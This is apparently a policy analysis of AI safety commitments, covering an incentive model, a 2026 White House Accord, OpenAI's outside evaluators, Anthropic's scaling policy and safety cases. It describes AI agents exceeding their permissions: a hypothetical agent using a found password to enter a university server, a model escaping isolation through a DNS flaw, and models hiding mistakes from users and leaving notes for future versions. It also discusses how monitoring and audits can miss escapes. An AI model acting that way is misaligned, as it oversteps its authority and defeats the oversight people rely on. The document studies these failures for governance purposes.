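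In an AI commitment, the counterparty is the principal and the company is the agent. Visible governance, such as committee meetings and written policies, is the measured task. The unmeasured task is actual care, for example when an engineer spends a week investigating a strange test result that nobody outside the company knows about. If the counterparty can't measure care at all, the best reward for governance is:

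b1 = (B1 − cB2) / (1 + r s²(1 − c²))

The symbols have these meanings:

- **b1** is the reward for each additional unit of measured governance.
- **B1** and **B2** are the benefits of one more unit of governance and one more unit of care.
- **c** is the effect of governance work on the cost of care. It is positive if governance makes additional care more expensive (substitutes), negative if it makes care cheaper (complements) and zero if the two are independent.
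- **r** is the company's aversion to risk.
- **s²** is the variance of the error in measuring governance.

The formula normalises the curvature of each task's own cost to 1, so each unit of a task the company does raises the cost of the next unit of that task by 1. The value of c must lie between −1 and 1.

The numerator is the net benefit of rewarding governance. Each additional unit of governance brings a benefit of B1, but it also leads the company to reduce care by c units, which reduces the benefit by cB2. If c is negative, the company takes more care, and the net benefit is larger. The denominator reduces the reward because measurement errors make the company's income uncertain, and a company that dislikes risk must receive compensation for that uncertainty.

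The table below shows the results when B1, B2, r and s² all equal 1. The last two columns compare the company's behaviour with what it would do without a reward.

| Governance and care are | c | Best reward (b1) | Change in governance | Change in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 |

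When the rewarded work and care are substitutes, even the best reward reduces care, and a larger reward would reduce it further. This assumes that the company takes some care without being paid for it, since otherwise there would be no care to reduce. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers teach some higher-level thinking without being paid for it.

The table also overstates the case for governance, because it is calculated with the same value for a unit of governance as for a unit of care. The public gains little from a committee that changes nothing else. If B1, the value of governance itself, is 0 and the other values stay at 1, the best reward for governance is 0.29 for complements, zero for independent tasks and −0.29 for substitutes. A counterparty should then encourage governance only where it makes care easier.

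Governance could make careful safety work easier. An engineer who finds a problem can take it to a committee, and a good incident log saves the next team from investigating the same failure from the beginning. But governance could also take time away from that work if the few people who understand a model's failures spend their weeks preparing documents for auditors.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to limit displacement. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the two kinds of task do not compete for the same person's time. An AI company could have compliance staff handle most of the auditors' requests. An employer can also restrict other activities that compete for the worker's attention. For an AI developer, the strongest competing activity may be the race to release the next model. A slower race would give developers more reason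 to be careful, but the subscribers' lawsuit challenges a joint agreement to slow down.

### Where the model fits badly

The model's reward rises with every unit of the measured task. But in a negotiated commitment, the company usually receives one benefit for a whole package, and a committee either exists or does not. Measuring whether it exists also involves little error. If s² is zero, the best rewards in the table become 1 for independent tasks, 0.5 for substitutes and 1.5 for complements, so their order does not change.

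The model also assumes that the contract maximises the combined benefit to principal and agent. The people whom an accident would harm are not parties to a negotiation over AI safety. Officials may value announcing a committee for its own sake, so B1 may be high for them even if it is close to zero for the public. Officials would then reward visible governance too generously, and the company would have no reason to object.

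A more serious problem is that the model treats governance as work that a single decision-maker does alongside care, but some governance terms change who decides. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release that the company's managers want, which could improve safety even if nobody at the company became more careful. The model can't represent this power. Whether governance and care are complements or substitutes in a real company is also an empirical question that the model can't settle.

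### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec (2003) notes in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that, in many areas of American law, a company faces less liability for misconduct, or none, if it has an "effective" internal compliance structure, such as a code of conduct with training and monitoring. She finds little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. She argues that they may largely serve to make a company look legitimate and lower its liability.

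Krawiec's explanation is that a company can easily imitate the signs of an effective system, while courts and regulators find it difficult to tell whether the system works, particularly after the event. Even a failure to prevent an offence does not by itself mean that a company's programme was ineffective under the federal sentencing guidelines she discusses. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt the visible structure and continue the misconduct. Honest companies are also harmed, because they have to buy additional structures of doubtful value to avoid harsh treatment if an employee breaks the law.

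Krawiec also objects to letting companies fill in the details of vague rules. The meaning of such a rule often becomes clear only when people implement and enforce it, and companies and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services have the greatest interest in a lenient meaning. The Accord has this weakness because the companies that promised to have controls will also meet to set the standards.

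She does not claim that compliance structures are inherently bad, and she believes most managers want to prevent violations. She mainly objects to the legal reward for having a compliance structure, not to voluntary commitments in general. The Accord does not reduce liability, but her argument would apply more directly if legislators later adopted its four layers and courts accepted them as proof that a company had been careful.

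Defenders of governance terms can reply that a formal structure creates records and puts people in a position to object. Even a committee set up for appearance may have a member who takes the job seriously. Suppose an engineer warns a safety committee that a model has been hiding its actions, and the company releases the model anyway. The minutes will include the warning, the committee's members will have to decide whether to act on it, and the company will find it harder to claim later that it knew nothing.

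The usefulness of records depends on who can read them. HACCP relies heavily on record-keeping, and federal inspectors have a right to see the records. But under the Accord, internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers that Crowell & Moring lists gives the government access to those reports. Companies may also write little in their minutes if they expect a court to read them. The people who can object need some independence too, because a committee member whose career depends on the launch is unlikely to oppose it. The California memorandum partly addresses this by keeping the committee's chair off the board of OpenAI's for-profit company.

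## The White House Accord of September 2026

The Accord calls for each company to set up four layers of safety control that apply during training and after release. Mascellino reports that President Trump published the text on his platform, Truth Social, with a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman, rather than its chief executive, Sam Altman.

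### One fault in four layers

Suppose a company is testing an agent, a model that can operate software on its own, by having it analyse weather data. Without being told to, the agent finds a password for a university's server in an old file, logs in and copies a better data set.

The first layer is internal controls. These draw on records of what models do and monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), including risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In the weather case, a good control would block the login, or at least alert staff and give them a log of the agent's actions. The control could fail if the agent connected through a channel the test needs, because the login would look like ordinary traffic. An alert may also achieve little if staff have already received hundreds that day.

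The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes the problems it finds. A good team would ask why the test environment could reach the university at all, rather than just delete the password and close the case as a hurried team might. It would then stage a harmless break-in to see whether the alarm goes off. If the first layer misses the real break-in, a staged one may be the team's only way to discover the gap. The Accord does not require the team to be independent of the people who build the controls or the managers who want to release the model.

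The third layer is an external auditor or evaluator, who depends on the company for records, models and interviews. The auditor might pick 50 alarms at random, check how the team handled each one, repeat the weather test on a newer model and report the findings to the board. But the auditor would never see the case if the contract covered only released models. The auditor may also have too much material to review. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

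The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, from the internal team and from the auditor, and it must ensure that identified problems get fixed. By then, the weather case may be reported in a single line, such as "one unauthorised access, resolved", which would not tell a director that the agent used someone else's password. The committee's independence may also be hard to achieve. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

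Reports go no further than the committee. The Accord does not require anyone to inform the government, or to tell the university that an agent copied its data, although laws might. Companies must fix only the problems that someone has identified, so a company that searches less thoroughly has less to fix. A cap on incidents would create the same incentive.

### Comparison with corporate risk control and financial audit

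Banks and other large companies have long used a similar structure, the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the managers who run an activity and are responsible for its risks, such as the heads of a bank's lending department. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, so that the managers it criticises cannot easily silence it. External auditors are outside the three lines.

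The Accord's internal controls correspond to the first line, while its internal team combines parts of the second and third. This could be a weakness if the same people help design a repair and later judge whether it works. A company could avoid this by splitting the team in two, which the Accord does not prohibit.

The Accord's third layer resembles a financial audit, but a financial auditor has much more guidance. For a listed American company, accounting standards determine matters such as when the company may count a sale as revenue, and auditing standards determine how the auditor gathers and judges evidence. The company writes neither set of standards. The auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual report, and American law provides for inspections of audit firms.

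The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly and establish such standards, but the Accord itself contains none. Until the standards exist, the auditor can only assess whether the controls are working "as intended", and the company decides what it intended. If the company in the weather case had meant to monitor only released models, a control that ignored the test agent would have worked as intended.

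Standards that companies write for themselves could still be useful, since the companies know most about how their models fail. OpenAI made a start in May 2026 with *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommends ways to design evaluations. The company hopes it will inform emerging standards. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that those organisations often design their research differently from one another. Two auditors could therefore examine the same controls and write reports that nobody could compare.

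The government may already have its own standard. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Auditors cannot openly test companies against the framework while it remains secret.

### What the text leaves out

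The Accord does not set an acceptable level of risk. If an auditor reported that a model breaks into outside systems once in every thousand runs, the committee could not tell from the text whether that is too often. The Accord also gives the committee no explicit power to stop a release. The committee could argue that it cannot "ensure" a repair if the company releases the model first, but the company's managers could dispute this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does not need this argument, because the California memorandum states that this committee can halt a release.

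The companies do not have to publish their auditors' reports or a summary of them. The Accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it, and until December it had no deadlines, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The White House assigned follow-up on the Accord to a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 3 December 2026 its members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. The list of companies now included SpaceX instead of xAI, which the September reports had named. CNA (2026) quotes much of the White House's statement on the meeting. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a longer passage about the roadmap for controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but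 the report's quotations match CNA's where the two overlap.

| Date | What each company is to do | Verb | What the date does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed" | The team's size, powers or independence |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | The completion of an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | "agreed" | The operation of those controls |
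| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "committed" | The content of the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" | The result of the review |

The weakest verb, "will aim to", applies to the committee meeting, which is probably the easiest of the five steps to arrange. A company whose committee never met could say that it had tried to hold a meeting. The strongest verb, "committed", applies to minimum standards that each company can apparently set as low as it likes. This mismatch between verbs and steps may be loose drafting in a press statement. For the team and the auditor, "agreed" is CNA's own word and not part of its quotation. None of the five steps carries a penalty, so the verb mainly affects how embarrassing it would be to miss a date.

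News reports have blurred these differences. The News International writes that the companies "must" take several of the steps. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to the measures in general. Going by CNA's quotations, "must" is too strong, and "will aim" is too weak for everything except the committee meeting.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company that meets the December deadline will hire its auditor at least a month before the minimum standards are due, and a committee that meets on the last permitted day may have to review compliance with standards adopted the same day. The first reviews will probably establish little more than whether a team, an auditor and a document exist.

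It is also unclear what the monitoring must cover. The December statement requires controls in "critical areas", which Faisal notes nobody has defined. It gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples but does not mention chemical threats, which the Accord includes. A definition might come from the task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). But the task force has 120 days for its work, which would run until about 12 February 2027, after both of the companies' deadlines.

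The statement partly clarifies the disputed clause on hacking. It describes controls that monitor models "to ensure" that they do not access systems in unexpected ways, which supports the reading that the companies promised controls rather than an absence of break-ins. It also uses "unexpected" where the Accord uses "unintended", so a company that had predicted a break-in could argue that it was not unexpected.

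### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI had begun to fill the third layer before the December meeting. On 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the Accord. The table combines project descriptions from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with the restrictions that Mother Jones reports. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but most of these restrictions come from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

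| Evaluator | What it examines | Access and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months inside OpenAI, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility |
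| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", without a detailed definition |

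Apollo Research's and METR's projects come closest to the Accord's third layer, because both will examine whether OpenAI's monitoring works. Transluce will examine the company's tests, which are one part of its controls. Goodfire's work is closer to the first layer, since it will help OpenAI debug its models. Goodfire plans to publish what it discovers, but ITPro reports that the main audience is OpenAI's researchers. American law bars a financial auditor from also keeping the client's books, because the auditor would then be checking its own work. Goodfire would have a similar conflict if it later had to judge controls it had helped improve. Judging by these descriptions, none of the four evaluators is meant to assess OpenAI's controls as a whole.

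The access is nevertheless deeper than in some of OpenAI's earlier arrangements. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether a malicious user could make its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b dangerous by retraining it. METR (2025) describes the review's scope as intentionally narrow, with guidelines from OpenAI on which recommendations were relevant. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. Under the new agreements, evaluators can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each project needs.

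Many researchers had expected more, because Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the Nightingale research group, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the weather case, an engineer without that approval who knew about a break-in that the monitoring had missed could not tell the evaluators in confidence.

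OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees and request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. This is better than a fixed list of interviewees, but OpenAI still controls access to the people who might criticise it.

OpenAI's announcement also includes protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods and publication. OpenAI says that public reports from independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk. If the evaluators publish full reports, OpenAI will have gone further than the Accord requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four organisations good choices and welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to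 make them. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord but do not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right, which suggests that the Accord's third layer is not very demanding.

### The commitments of 2023

Outside testing was already part of the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) provides for internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The companies also promised to invest in cybersecurity, share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do.

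These were mostly process terms. The Accord keeps the outside testing and adds a governance term, under which a board committee receives the results. It drops the promise of public reports and does not mention completing an assessment before release. It also covers fewer companies. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord.

One weakness of the earlier commitments remains. In July 2023, the journalists O'Brien and Miller observed that those commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Accord says the auditor must be independent and external, but each company still chooses its own.

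### Supporters and critics

President Trump compared the Accord to a constitution, while Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, as Hindustan Times reports. The text presents the measures as a way to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* adds that the signatories committed themselves to the measures whether or not these later become law. Supporters can also point out that within about nine weeks, the Accord, which originally had no dates, had gained five deadlines, and one signatory had let outside researchers into its offices. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

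Critics have questioned how strict and clear the controls are, and Baker Botts notes that they do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. A developer that did not sign can release an equally capable model without any of the four layers. Faisal says the calendar is the Accord's only means of enforcement. Separately, the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair is also a vice chair of the task force, is investigating several AI companies under existing law.

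Zuckerberg's description is easier to test than Trump's, because a starting point for industry-wide standards should lead to standards that several companies share and outsiders can read. The December statement promises only "minimum internal standards", so the six companies could meet the January deadline with six different documents and keep them all private.

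## Terms tied to a measured result

Unlike the Accord, threshold pledges set a level at which a company must act, which brings them closer to outcome terms. Companies usually make these pledges in frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

### From a danger to a decision

Under a threshold pledge, a company names a danger, sets a level, tests its model against that level, and adds safeguards or stops if the model reaches it. For biological weapons, the company might set the level at a model that gives significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. Testers then try to get such help from the model. If they succeed, the company filters dangerous requests or withholds the model.

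Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists rivals from several countries, including OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. If its safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

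The promised action is drastic, but each company judges what is intolerable and chooses the threshold that triggers the action. The signatories agreed to work with governments and others on the thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but a company could still keep its promise by choosing a threshold that its models will not reach for years.

A company can also revise the other links in the chain. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and has kept an unusually full public record of its changes. The table draws on Anthropic's list of updates and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

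| Link | Who controls it | A change or decision by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | The company | In February 2026 it removed nuclear and radiological risks and added sabotage by AI systems |
| Set a level | The company | In the same month it replaced a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work with one for doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Test the model | The company, sometimes with outside testers | In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six |
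| Compare | The company's experts | In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold |
| Add safeguards or stop | Executives, with some board oversight | In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop |

Some of these changes had sensible reasons. For example, Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. A more basic difficulty arose with Opus 4.6, when Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had mitigated the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after making this judgement. It had already published a report on the risk of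 sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not avoided the subject, although the timing looks convenient.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and deciding whether they do requires judgement even when the measurement is clear.

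### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic publicly promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

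Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also claims that the highest security standard some people had in mind is not currently achievable.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whether or not other companies do the same. Protection strong enough to stop states from stealing a model is now only something Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

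One of the two documents Anthropic added to its policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals, launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals describe activities, so meeting them does not show that any risk fell.

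The terms for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, come closer to being tied to a measured result. In these reports, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, cover some models that only employees can use, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models add more. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

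Anthropic's policy requires an outside expert to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic also commissions a check of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

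Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. It makes no promise for the situation that worried it when it rewrote the policy, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

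### Was the old pledge worth keeping?

Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from a regulator. Anthropic will probably attract less if it admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without adopting the new reports, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

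Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The text of the pledge does seem to have been this weak, but that doesn't excuse Anthropic for going more than two years without correcting the impression that it was stronger.

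The central disagreement is about what a pause by one company would achieve. Anthropic expects rivals to carry on. Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but argue that a pause would be a credible warning and could push governments to act.

Later in 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. Leading companies can evidently pause briefly without a guarantee that others will join them. But a pause of days or weeks sets a company back much less than waiting for a safeguard that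 nobody has yet invented, so Anthropic's argument about long pauses remains untested.

OpenAI has since proposed a threshold that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what the model does. A shared limit would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, but OpenAI does not specify who would enforce it.

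The proposed measure combines perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces that follow, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. The calculation is precise, but the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

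### Safety cases

Anthropic's new policy calls for a "strong argument" at each threshold because Anthropic considers fixed lists of controls too rigid. Other industries call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides a claim about a result into smaller claims and provides evidence for each.

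Breaking a claim into parts can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a developer claims that a model will break into an outside system undetected in fewer than 1 in 100,000 training runs. With invented figures, the safety case could rest on three smaller claims:

- The model tries to escape in at most 1 in 100 runs.
- The sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, fails to stop at most 1 in 100 attempts.
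- The monitoring misses at most 1 in 10 of the escapes that follow.

Multiplying the three rates gives 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the developer could support these rates with 300 ordinary runs, 300 staged attempts and 30 staged escapes, all without a failure. Testing the combined rate directly would take 300,000 runs without a failure. The overall confidence would be somewhat below 95%, since any of the three tests could pass by chance.

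The larger weakness is that staged events may be easier to handle than real ones. A model capable enough to escape might also be able to avoid the monitoring. If the monitoring misses half of all real escapes, undetected break-ins happen in 1 in 20,000 runs, five times as often as claimed. The developer can also overlook an escape route. In the incident of 20 September, a model got around OpenAI's network isolation through a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Staged escapes would have revealed this flaw only if someone had thought to try that route.

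Eight days after that incident, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

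*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that under the proposed guidelines developers should measure how often a model recognises a test and set a level that blocks further training. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that it does not learn to disguise that reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by employees or customers.

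A safety case also needs somebody who can reject it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would give a veto over a training run to each of several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Several vetoes are better than one, but all these people work for the company. In the nuclear industry, an outside regulator can reject a weak case.

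OpenAI had started to use safety cases by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety and Security Committee may oversee these decisions, though OpenAI does not say that the committee must see each one.

### Published counts of incidents

A company could also publish the number of incidents it finds without promising a maximum. Outsiders would see a trend, and the company would not break a promise by finding more. The trend is meaningful only if the company keeps the definition of an incident fixed and states how much activity it monitored.

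OpenAI has begun to publish reports of incidents, but not a count of this kind. On 16 September 2026 it released six reports on unexpected or unauthorised model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In these cases, models had hidden mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves and uploaded files to the internet so they could cite them. OpenAI cautioned that the reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

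The definition of an incident can determine whether the public hears of an event. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed its agents' activity on a German wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A fixed definition that covered any unauthorised use of an outside website would have required OpenAI to disclose the wiki activity.

A count of incidents is more useful if the company also measures how many its monitoring misses. An evaluator can stage harmless break-ins and record the share that the company detects. In the earlier example of a cap on intrusions, the company reported eight intrusions and then 16. Dividing these counts by its detection rates of 20% and 80% gives 40 and 20, which shows that intrusions fell by half. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the staged break-ins resemble real ones, and the estimate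 will be rough when there are few incidents.

### Pay

A company that ties pay to safety gives its executives a personal stake in the result. According to IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines would make the managers in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. Reviews often influence bonuses, so this partly ties pay to safety, but the guidelines as reported do not set an amount.

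The effect depends on what is measured. Suppose a head of research has a $1 million bonus that shrinks by $100,000 for every recorded break-in. She can protect her bonus by making models safer or by keeping poorer records. If the bonus instead depends on the share of staged break-ins that her team detects, poorer records cost her money. She might then neglect safety work that isn't measured, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

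A board can respond to this by using its discretion to reduce a bonus for conduct that it can see but could not prove in court, provided the directors are willing to do so. A bonus may also be paid before an incident is known. The earliest case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from October 2025, and a bonus for 2025 would normally have been paid before the disclosure. A company could hold back part of each bonus for several years and cancel it if a serious incident came to light.

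### The clause on unintended access, written three ways

The following versions of the Accord's clause on hacking are an illustration. No company has signed them, and the numbers are only examples.

**Outcome term:** "The company's models will not enter any outside system without the permission of its operator."

An example of a governance term is "A board committee with a majority of independent directors has the power to stop any training, test or release in which a model could enter an outside system without permission."

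**Combined term:**

- **Definition.** Unauthorised access means that a model enters an outside system without its operator's permission, or connects to the internet when the written rules for the run forbid it. The company's intentions are irrelevant.
- **Detection.** The company monitors every run in which a model can use tools. Each quarter an evaluator stages 200 harmless break-ins without warning, and the company must detect at least 180.
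- **Report.** The company informs the counterparty and the operator of the affected system within five days of the first alert, unless it has shown that the alert was false.
- **Pause.** If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the run stops automatically.
- **Outside confirmation.** The run restarts only after an evaluator whom the counterparty has approved confirms that the company has fixed the cause.

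| Version | Main cost to the company | Who can verify it | How the company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Hard to predict, since it depends on how many break-ins occur and what each one costs | The victim, if it notices; otherwise mostly the company | Monitor less, or dispute whether the operator gave permission |
| Governance | Directors' time and some delays | Anyone who can read the board's resolutions | Appoint agreeable directors, or tell them little |
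| Combined | Extra computing, staff on call, stopped runs and the evaluator's fees | The evaluator for detection and repairs; the counterparty and victims for late reports | Tune the monitoring to staged break-ins, or dismiss real alerts as false |

OpenAI's existing practice gives some idea of what the combined term would cost. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers when models run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, and it says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is therefore technically plausible, but false alarms could be expensive if they stopped a large run several times a week.

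The detection duty includes a measured result that the parties can verify, because the evaluator stages the break-ins and knows how many there were. Because of chance, a company with a true detection rate of 90% would still fall short of the required 180 out of 200 in about 44% of quarters. With a true rate of 94%, it would fall short in only about 1% of quarters, so a sensible company would aim well above the minimum.

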